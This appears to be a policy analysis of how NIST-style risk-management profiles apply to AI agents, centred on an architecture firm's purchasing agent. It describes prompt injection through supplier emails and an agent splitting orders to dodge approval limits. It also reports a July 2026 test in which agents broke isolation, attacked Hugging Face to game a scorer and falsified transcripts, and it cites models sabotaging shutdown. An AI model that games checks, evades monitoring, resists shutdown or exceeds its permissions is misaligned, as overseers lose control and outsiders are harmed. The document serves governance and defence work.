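OpenAI's Critical rating, like most thresholds for severe risk, applies to a model. An AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act towards a goal with limited human direction, so two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks. If an agent only drafts emails, a person can catch a mistake before sending the email, but an agent that also has access to a mailbox and a company credit card can make a payment based on the same mistake.

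NIST does not appear to have issued a profile for agents by early December 2026. Researchers at Berkeley published one in February, and US agencies have since helped write two sets of guidance on related problems.

### What changes when a system acts

Suppose an architecture firm gives its office manager an agent that answers email and buys supplies with a company card. The damage the agent can do depends first on its permissions. If the card has a $20,000 limit, a run of bad orders could cost the firm that much before anyone noticed. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that organisations often grant permissions too broadly. One of their examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

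Tools expose the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a website or supplier sends back. A chatbot that followed such instructions might give a bad answer, while the agent might pay a false invoice. Memory can make the problem last. If the agent saves a fake supplier's details in March, it may place an order with that supplier in May, and a test that starts with an empty memory would not reveal this.

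Errors also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, so if one invents a delivery date, another can plan its schedule around it.

The AI RMF covers whole systems, not just models, and calls for monitoring after release. But several of its outcomes are much easier to achieve when a system stays the same between testing and use. Under Map 1.1, for example, a firm can record that its agent "buys office supplies", but it can't list in advance the smaller goals the agent will break each request into.

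Agents most weaken the assumption that an organisation can test a model, approve it and rely on the result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists four changes that can alter an agent's risk: an update to its model, new tools, different credentials and a changed environment. Tools can also be dangerous in combination. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190. A firm might find that an agent's mailbox and payment card are each safe separately, then discover that together they let a stranger's email trigger a payment.

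Manage 2.4, which calls for a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, is also harder to apply to agents. An agent may already have passed part of its work to other agents, which keep running after someone stops the first one.

### The Berkeley agentic profile

Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile at the centre that produced the earlier Berkeley profile for general-purpose models. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers the advertising industry, the profile extends the AI RMF to systems that plan over several steps, pursue sub-goals, use outside software and delegate tasks. Madkour and colleagues argue that most existing frameworks concentrate on models and may miss risks that come from an agent's tools, environment and interactions with other agents.

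PPC Land counts seven categories of risk and describes six:

- Discrimination and toxicity. Feedback loops can amplify bias, and people with better agents may gain an advantage over everyone else.
- Privacy and security. Agents may leak what they have stored in memory, and a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.
- Misinformation. Other agents may reuse one agent's false output.
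- Misuse. An agent could automate several stages of a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological attack.
- Human-computer interaction. People may rely too heavily on an agent that seems human, or tell it too much.
- Loss of control. An agent may act faster than anyone can respond, copy itself, hide its abilities or interfere with a shutdown.

The last category gets the most guidance. Madkour and colleagues also recommend assessing agents in groups, because an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it works with others.

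The profile grades autonomy on a six-level scale, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the user only observes. Oversight should increase with the level. At L4 and L5, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, a full log of activity, and permissions based on the agent's role.

The scale is useful, but it measures how involved people are, not how much damage the agent could do. An L5 agent that sorts holiday photos is probably less dangerous than a lower-level agent that can pay invoices. Madkour and colleagues partly address this by recommending real-time failure detection, particularly for agents that take high-stakes, irreversible actions. A firm should therefore rate the consequences separately, as the OCC suggests for banks.

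### An agent with a mailbox and a card

The table applies some of the profile's main additions to the architecture firm's agent. The middle column follows PPC Land's account.

| Function | What Madkour and colleagues add | What the firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies on an agent's authority, tools and sub-goals, with separate duties for developers, vendors, buyers and users | Lets the agent buy supplies but not sign contracts, and makes the vendor disclose its level of autonomy |
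| Map | Risks that emerge when abilities combine or agents interact | Works out what someone could do with both the mailbox and the card |
| Measure | Tests of actions under realistic conditions, including partial failures and deadlines, and comparisons with people and with past results | Sends the agent false invoices while it has a card that can't pay |
| Manage | Minimum access, human review of risky or unusual actions, and partial or complete shutdown | Gives it a prepaid card with $1,500 a week, which the manager can freeze while email keeps working |

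The firm should test the agent on a fairly large number of false invoices. If the agent pays one of 20, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. The firm should also repeat the test when the vendor updates the model or adds a tool, since either change could alter the failure rate.

Human review is harder to design. To limit misinformation, Madkour and colleagues recommend that a person approve any communication that goes outside the organisation, but the profile also warns of decision fatigue. Suppose the agent sends 40 such emails and places ten orders a day. At 30 seconds each, the manager could review them all in 25 minutes. But if one action in 500 is wrong, the manager will see a mistake only about once every ten working days, and will probably have stopped reading carefully by then.

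Its three-tier approach to oversight seems more workable. Software monitors routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handles the most critical. The firm could let the agent confirm delivery times without approval but require approval for new suppliers and orders above $200. This would not satisfy the recommendation to approve every outside message, so the firm would have to choose between that recommendation and the tiered approach.

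Even a clear spending rule can fail. Suppose the manager asks for 60 folding chairs at $50 each. The total is $3,000, well above the approval limit, but the agent could place 15 orders of four chairs each. Each order would cost $200, so none would need approval. The weekly cap would stop the agent after seven orders. A rule that added up all the orders from one request would stop it at the second.

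GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a similar incident, in which an assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The user got the booking, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The firm should therefore also consider what its agent might do to suppliers and other customers.

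Logs would help the firm investigate such cases. To protect privacy, Madkour and colleagues recommend recording only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting the logs and limiting how long the firm keeps them.

### NIST's initiative and the missing federal profile

NIST's centre for AI standards launched its agent programme in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three parts: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging shared protocols that let agents work together, and researching security and identity. The launch announcement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026), mentions agents that manage email and shop for goods, so the programme covers the kind of agent the architecture firm uses.

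That spring, NIST asked for comments on agent security and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on the subject. Identity matters to the architecture firm because if an agent logs in as the office manager, nobody can tell from the records which of them ordered the chairs.

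The initiative could produce technical standards that a profile would later cite, but it does not provide outcomes that the firm can compare with its own practices. NIST's planned control overlays for agents and its draft catalogue of attacks do not provide them either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has drafted a proposal for an agent profile, which is not a NIST document.

The lack of a shared profile causes practical problems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* observes that banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each describe agents in their own vocabulary, which makes it hard to compare one bank's agents with another's. The April 2026 revision of the banking regulators' model guidance left agents out, so it did not provide a common vocabulary either.

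### The April guidance on adopting agents

The guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most useful of the government documents for the architecture firm. The partners are CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from the United States, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April, and CISA (2026) announced it a day later.

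The agencies divide the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and unclear accountability. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the firm's situation, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews its permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

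To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, checking its authority continuously, and stopping it from changing its own permissions. They also recommend running agents in environments where the agents can't write to the logs. This advice is more specific than the AI RMF's outcomes, and some of it is nearly as detailed as a security control.

The agencies are also stricter than Madkour and colleagues about which work an agent should do. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to consider simpler alternatives, including dropping a task that has little value. The prepaid card might meet that standard, since it limits the loss to $1,500 a week. The mailbox probably doesn't, because it contains clients' plans and staff's personal details. The firm could give the agent a separate address for suppliers,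 which would remove much of the risk without new technology.

### The October practices for training and evaluation

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's centre wrote with the NSA and CISA, covers an earlier stage. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers may use them too. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

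One of the main additions is the definition of a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be implicit, and the incident counts even if no outsider is harmed. A near-miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

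The definition distinguishes between two failures that could look the same on the architecture firm's bank statement. If the agent split the chair order to avoid approval, that could be a control incident, provided the firm considered it significant. That failure calls for a better spending rule. If the agent paid a false invoice because of an attacker's hidden instructions, that would not be a control incident, because the definition counts those actions as instructed. The firm would instead need better defences against malicious email.

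The other large addition is reporting to affected parties and the government, and sharing information with the public, all of which the agencies recommend. Before restarting the agents, the developer should check and strengthen the controls meant to contain them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the agencies want senior executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and developers more willing to work with external auditors.

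NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The planned follow-up includes revising NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do. The architecture firm, for example, can freeze a card but probably can't find out why the vendor's model split the order.

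### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI happened during an evaluation of how well agents could exploit flaws in software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

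In the evaluation, many of the agents were unintentionally given tasks with no solution. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Several measures from the profile and the federal guidance are relevant to what happened.

| Recommended measure | Premise at stake | What Wijk and colleagues found |
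|---|---|---|
| Limit communication between agents | The barriers between agents work | The agents found a way around them |
| Test groups of agents | Results for one agent predict what many will do | Together, agents achieved things they could not have achieved alone |
| State the limits of the task | An agent that recognises a limit will respect it | Agents joined the attack although their reasoning recognised that it was out of scope |
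| Protect logs from agents | A transcript is a faithful record | About 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsified parts |

The AI RMF's usual sequence, in which an organisation tests a system and then decides whether to release it, also failed. That sequence depends on testing being fairly safe, but here the test itself harmed an outside company. Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also disclosed escapes from test environments that summer, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

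Closer monitoring could have helped. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July and the attack on 11 July, so an alert about the first unexpected messages would have given OpenAI more than two days to respond. But people could not have read everything, because the agents sent an average of roughly ten messages and files a minute over about five days.

Madkour and colleagues suggest using "guardian" agents to watch other agents in lower-stakes settings. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress that developers already rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests. Johnson reads the October guidance as a warning against depending on AI monitors alone. A sensible arrangement would use ordinary software to block unauthorised connections, AI to search the logs and people to investigate the alerts.

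The profile's advice on incentives fits the incident less well. Madkour and colleagues warn that agents rewarded only for beating their peers may sabotage those peers. In July the agents cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The profile's advice to prevent covert channels by limiting what agents can share is more relevant.

None of this proves that following the profile would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI against the profile. They had six days at the company, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and lacked data on a small fraction of the relevant activity. Their main findings still give good reason to doubt that instructions and nominal isolation are enough.

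### Whether the controls assume a cooperative agent

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but makes the broader criticism that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". The critic promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, which is some reason for caution, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

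Under Map 3.5, Madkour and colleagues recommend human checkpoints after a set time without supervision, a set number of calls to other software, or a request outside the agent's scope. The critic objects that the agent may have made the important decisions by then. If the architecture firm had no spending cap and set a checkpoint after every ten orders, its agent would have spent $2,000 on chairs before the first checkpoint.

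The second part is about shutdown. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. That result shows that a developer can't assume compliance, though it doesn't measure how often the firm's purchasing agent would resist. Stopping one agent also doesn't cancel the tasks it has given to other agents. Finally, the critic says that fixed permissions suit a system with a fixed scope, while agents choose new tools and request new access as they work.

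Many of the profile's controls don't depend on the agent's cooperation, which is the best reply to its critics. PPC Land reports that Madkour and colleagues recommend checking an agent's plans before it carries them out, which partly answers the complaint that the oversight they propose comes too late. They also want protections outside the model's reasoning and safeguards against attempts to avoid shutdown. They recommend treating an agent as untrusted and confining it strictly when developers can't see its reasoning well enough.

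If the architecture firm's bank enforces the $1,500 weekly spending limit, the limit holds even if the agent ignores an instruction to stay under it. Freezing the card also stops any other agent from using it. The firm can't recall an email or cancel every order, so it should put the limits in place before the agent starts work.

That reply only partly defends the profile, because outside barriers can also have flaws, as OpenAI's did. The critic's alternatives have the same problem. A filter that allows only approved actions doesn't help if the agent finds a way around it, or if 15 approved orders add up to a purchase that no one would have approved. The October guidance is more realistic. It advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently" and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

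## Whether profiles improve risk management

A profile's advice protects people only if organisations act on it and the actions work. The general case for profiles depends on four premises:

1. A framework written for every sector leaves open choices that depend on the setting.
2. People who know the setting can make those choices better than the framework's authors.
3. Organisations will follow a profile even though they don't have to.
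4. Following it reduces harm.

### Open choices and expert knowledge

The AI RMF doesn't prescribe a fairness test or a risk tolerance. The top priorities in NIST's roadmap for the framework include guidance on setting reasonable tolerances and on balancing the characteristics of trustworthy AI against each other. A large bank with its own validators might make these choices well without a profile, but a 40-employee credit union probably couldn't. Profiles should therefore help most in organisations that lack specialists.

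Knowing the setting also helps. The four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model needed different alert thresholds, ranging from 14 to 37, to catch the same share of cases. Neither NIST's framework nor a national healthcare profile could have specified those numbers. A national profile could recommend a method for choosing the threshold, such as a silent test on the hospital's own patients, and leave the choice to the hospital.

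Authors who know enough to make a choice may still avoid it, so they need to be willing to commit to an answer as well as have the expertise. More than 100 financial organisations took part in the work on the sector's 230 control objectives, yet a bank still has to decide for itself how many wrong answers its chatbot may give.

### Whether organisations follow voluntary frameworks

NIST warns in the AI RMF that using the framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives" for effective risk management. No public survey appears to have counted the organisations that follow an AI RMF profile.

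The available surveys cover broader topics than profiles. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide, and 43% had no formal framework for managing AI risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026). The other businesses might follow the AI RMF, an ISO standard or a policy of their own. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 11% of respondents strongly agreed that organisations pay enough attention to ethical standards when they adopt AI. This measures opinion, and the respondents may have been thinking of organisations other than their own.

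The CSF has a longer record, dating to 2014. GAO, the congressional auditor, has repeatedly checked whether federal agencies know how widely the 16 critical infrastructure sectors use it. In GAO's 2018 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, agency officials said the framework's voluntary nature made it hard to collect this information. A trade association and several universities had also tried to measure its use, but none could establish how widely a whole sector had adopted it.

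In 2020, GAO interviewed 12 organisations from six sectors, and all 12 used the CSF fully or partly. Because GAO had selected the organisations, the result can't be used to estimate what share of all operators use the CSF. By 2022, according to GAO, the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, begun to do so in four, and taken no steps in the other nine.

The US government still did not know how widely most sectors used its best-known cybersecurity framework eight years after publishing it. The AI RMF is less than four years old, and there are no figures on the use of its profiles. Any claim that profiles are widely used is therefore a guess, though the lack of figures does not show that organisations ignore them.

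### Evidence of changed practice

An organisation can adopt a framework without changing how it manages risk. MeriTalk's *Critical Infrastructure Agencies Must Fully Adopt NIST Cyber Framework, GAO Says* notes that the 12 organisations interviewed in 2020 reported "varying levels" of improvement from the CSF, such as identifying risks and applying common standards. They were judging their own work, and they might have made some of these changes without the CSF.

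The best figure on practice comes from the water sector. According to GAO, the Environmental Protection Agency checked 146 water utilities and found that their use of the security controls it recommends had risen by 32%. This is more convincing than a general claim of improvement because it is based on a count of controls, but it does not show how much of the increase was due to the CSF or whether the controls stopped any attacks. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that 11 of the 16 sectors could not identify any improvements from the CSF, though many of them had never measured its use.

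The closest thing to a test of the AI RMF used simulated employees. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, gave the framework to the language model GPT-5.5 and told it to play one of four roles at a lender. The lender used either a model that scored loan applicants or an AI assistant that helped staff assess them. Each simulated employee faced one of three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, or staff who relied on the system more than the lender intended.

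The researchers had five responses for each combination, 120 in total, and a language model scored them. A response counted as improving governance if, for example, it got a warning to someone with authority and brought a decision back to the staff who had to carry it out.

| Simulated role | Responses that improved governance |
|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
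| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

All 120 responses turned the AI RMF into sensible tasks for the role, but only 57 improved governance, and only 22 plausibly reduced a risk. Responses about the scoring model plausibly reduced a risk more often (17 of 60) than those about the assistant (five of 60). None of the 20 responses about staff relying too much on the assistant reduced that risk.

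Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference between roles to differences in authority. The system owner is likely to notice first that loan officers are copying the assistant's text without reading it, but may have no power to stop them. A profile could help by specifying who may suspend a system and how quickly a warning must reach that person. The landlord's target for its off switch specified who may suspend the system.

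Executives scored well partly because the scoring rewards access to authority, which executives have by definition. The simulated employees also understood the AI RMF and their own organisation unusually well, and they faced no budget or deadline pressure. More importantly, every response used the AI RMF and none used a profile, so the results are no evidence that the framework is better than no framework or that a profile is better than the framework alone. The Berkeley researchers' ratings of four models don't show that a profile has an effect either.

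### Evidence of fewer harms

No study appears to have tested whether organisations that follow an AI RMF profile cause less harm than similar organisations that don't. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) promised evaluations, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST does not appear to have published such an evaluation by early December 2026. In its roadmap, NIST also promises case studies, but says its part in this work depends on its resources.

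Some cybersecurity research has measured harm, but it concerns laws rather than profiles. *What Work?* used quasi-experiments, which compare organisations under a rule with similar ones outside it, without random assignment. It found that New York's cybersecurity regulations for financial firms reduced data breaches, but that the effect does not carry over to every context. Kesari (2024) compared reports of identity theft in states that, at different times, passed laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. He found that the effect depended on what each law contained.

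Both findings suggest that profiles should be evaluated individually rather than as a group. If the effect of a disclosure law depends on its provisions, a profile that sets a 2% error limit could easily have a different effect from one that only recommends "appropriate" testing.

Researchers could test a profile in a randomized trial. For example, a landlords' association could give a tenant-screening profile to a random half of its members this year and to the other half next year. After the first year, an outside team could check how many rejections in each half relied on another person's eviction record. If the profile cut the rate from 6% to 4%, the team would need about 1,900 rejections from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if landlords varied a lot. A large association could provide that many. This method would not work for a profile meant to prevent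 catastrophes, because too few occur to compare. Researchers would have to test that profile's safeguards instead.

### Undemanding authors and overlapping profiles

One general objection is that companies will write profiles they can easily satisfy. The financial framework, with its 230 objectives, shows that a profile can require a lot of paperwork and still set few requirements for results. A better test of a profile is whether a company could complete every task in it and still fail because its system harmed too many people.

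One argument for industry authors is that they know which safeguards are practical, and that a strict profile protects no one if companies ignore it. The hiring framework had more input from disability advocates than from employers, and there is little sign that employers use it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify leaving out the people who bear the risk. A landlords' association could let tenants' groups help set the error limit, and could publish any disagreement about it.

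Publicity may also make companies take a profile more seriously. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) found that public scrutiny after data breaches pushed firms towards substantive security measures rather than symbolic ones. If a landlord published both the limit in its profile and its results, journalists and tenants could check the results against the limit.

Another objection is that there will be too many profiles. NIST encourages organisations and individuals to write their own, jointly or independently, and nobody has to approve them. A hospital that uses a chatbot to interview job applicants could have separate guidance on healthcare, hiring, generative AI and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity team might want to keep every conversation for a year to investigate attacks, while its hiring team might want to delete applicants' remarks about their disabilities within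 a month.

Profiles that use the AI RMF's subcategories share an index, so the hospital could file one security test under Measure 2.7 for all four purposes. It could also see that both teams were making demands about the same conversation records, but it would still have to resolve the conflict by deciding how long to keep them.

### The order to revise the AI RMF

Because profiles use the AI RMF as a common index, they also all depend on its text. On 23 July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." The recommendation appeared in a part of the plan on free speech, which also said that AI bought by the government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March slide deck,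 listed the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan.

The order only partly matches the framework's text. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* pointed out that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework's 72 outcomes do not mention climate change either, although Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. The heading of the category Govern 3 does mention diversity, equity and inclusion, and Map 1.2 refers to demographic diversity. NIST has not published the new wording, so the changes in the table are only possibilities.

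| Outcome in version 1.0 | Possible change | Effect on a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.1: a diverse team informs decisions | NIST drops demographics from its examples of diversity and keeps disciplines and expertise | Advice to include disabled people on a hiring team goes further than the outcome |
| Govern 3.2: policies define people's roles in overseeing AI | NIST deletes all of Govern 3 | Advice on who may overrule a model has no outcome to support |
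| Measure 2.12: environmental impact is assessed | NIST deletes it | A data centre's energy target becomes the profile's own addition |
| Govern 5.1: outsiders' feedback is considered | It becomes Govern 4.1 after NIST renumbers the list | A reader who looks up 5.1 finds an outcome about suppliers |

A revision could remove more than the White House intended. NIST put human oversight of AI (Govern 3.2) in the same category as workforce diversity, so deleting the whole category would also remove Govern 3.2.

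Renumbering could do the most damage because readers might not notice it. If NIST deleted Govern 3 and moved up the categories after it, seven other subcategories would get new codes. In the financial framework, whose codes contain NIST's, objective 6.1.1 on choosing third-party AI would then refer to a subcategory that no longer existed, and a bank would see that something was wrong. But code 5.1 would still exist with a different meaning, so a bank could file its evidence on customer feedback under supplier risk. NIST could avoid this by leaving the number 3 unused.

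Profile authors can also protect themselves by naming the version they used and copying each outcome's wording next to its code. NIST has promised a table of changes between versions, which would help them update. PEAT arranged its hiring framework by the employer's work instead of NIST's categories, so renumbering would hardly affect it. But this arrangement also makes it hard for employers to tell which of NIST's outcomes they have achieved.

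The best reply to this objection is that deleting an outcome from the framework does not forbid anyone from pursuing it. An employer may still include disabled people on its hiring team, and discrimination law still applies. Advice should survive deletions best when it has a justification that doesn't depend on the framework. The State Department based its profile on international human rights norms, which NIST can't revise. But that profile is now archived, so its independence from NIST's text did not protect it from a change of government.

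### Binding rules and certification

Governments and customers have alternatives to profiles. A government can set compulsory rules, and a company can have an outside auditor certify that it meets a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

| | Profile | Binding rule | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to use it | No one, unless a contract requires it | Every organisation that the rule covers | No one, unless a customer insists |
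| Who checks | The organisation or a reviewer it chooses | A regulator or a court | An outside auditor |
| What it can cover | Tests, limits and safeguards for one setting | Duties and minimum results | Policies, roles and reviews |

The case for binding rules is strongest when the people at risk can't protect themselves. Suppose the landlord with the 2% limit and a competitor with a 10% limit each rejected 1,200 applicants a year and only just met their limits. The landlord would wrongly reject 24 people and the competitor 120. A voluntary profile might never affect the competitor, but a legal limit would apply to it and stop it from saving money by checking fewer records. Binding rules also have some support from the evidence in New York, which profiles lack.

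Rules can be as unstable as profiles, though. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). Such a defence can free a company from liability even if the facts alleged against it are true, which gave companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework. But Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so a company that adopted the AI RMF for legal protection has to check whether the new law still offers it.

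A defence based on the AI RMF alone would also have been generous, because a company that follows it sets its own risk tolerance. Legislators could instead tie the defence to a profile with a stated limit, which would give the 2% landlord, but not the 10% landlord, some protection in court.

Certification is most useful to customers who can't inspect a supplier. The engineering company with 800 employees can't examine how its AI vendor approves updates. If the vendor has 300 such customers, one audit can replace 300 sets of questions to the vendor. The certificate would give the company some confidence that the vendor has a process for updates and follows it. It would not show that the assistant keeps salaries secret, so the company would still need to test the assistant with its own 400 questions.

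Profiles have the advantage when a technology is new or a setting is unusual. Researchers at Berkeley published a detailed profile for AI agents in February 2026, two months before US banking regulators left agents out of their new model guidance. Authors can correct a profile without waiting for a legislature, and regulators can later adopt the parts that work. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* suggests that the Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark for regulators even though it is voluntary.

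Tenant screening seems ready for a binding limit, because wrong records are easy to count and applicants can do little to avoid them. The architecture firm's purchasing agent is a better subject for a profile, because no one yet knows which limits on such agents work best, and the firm bears most of the loss if it chooses badly.
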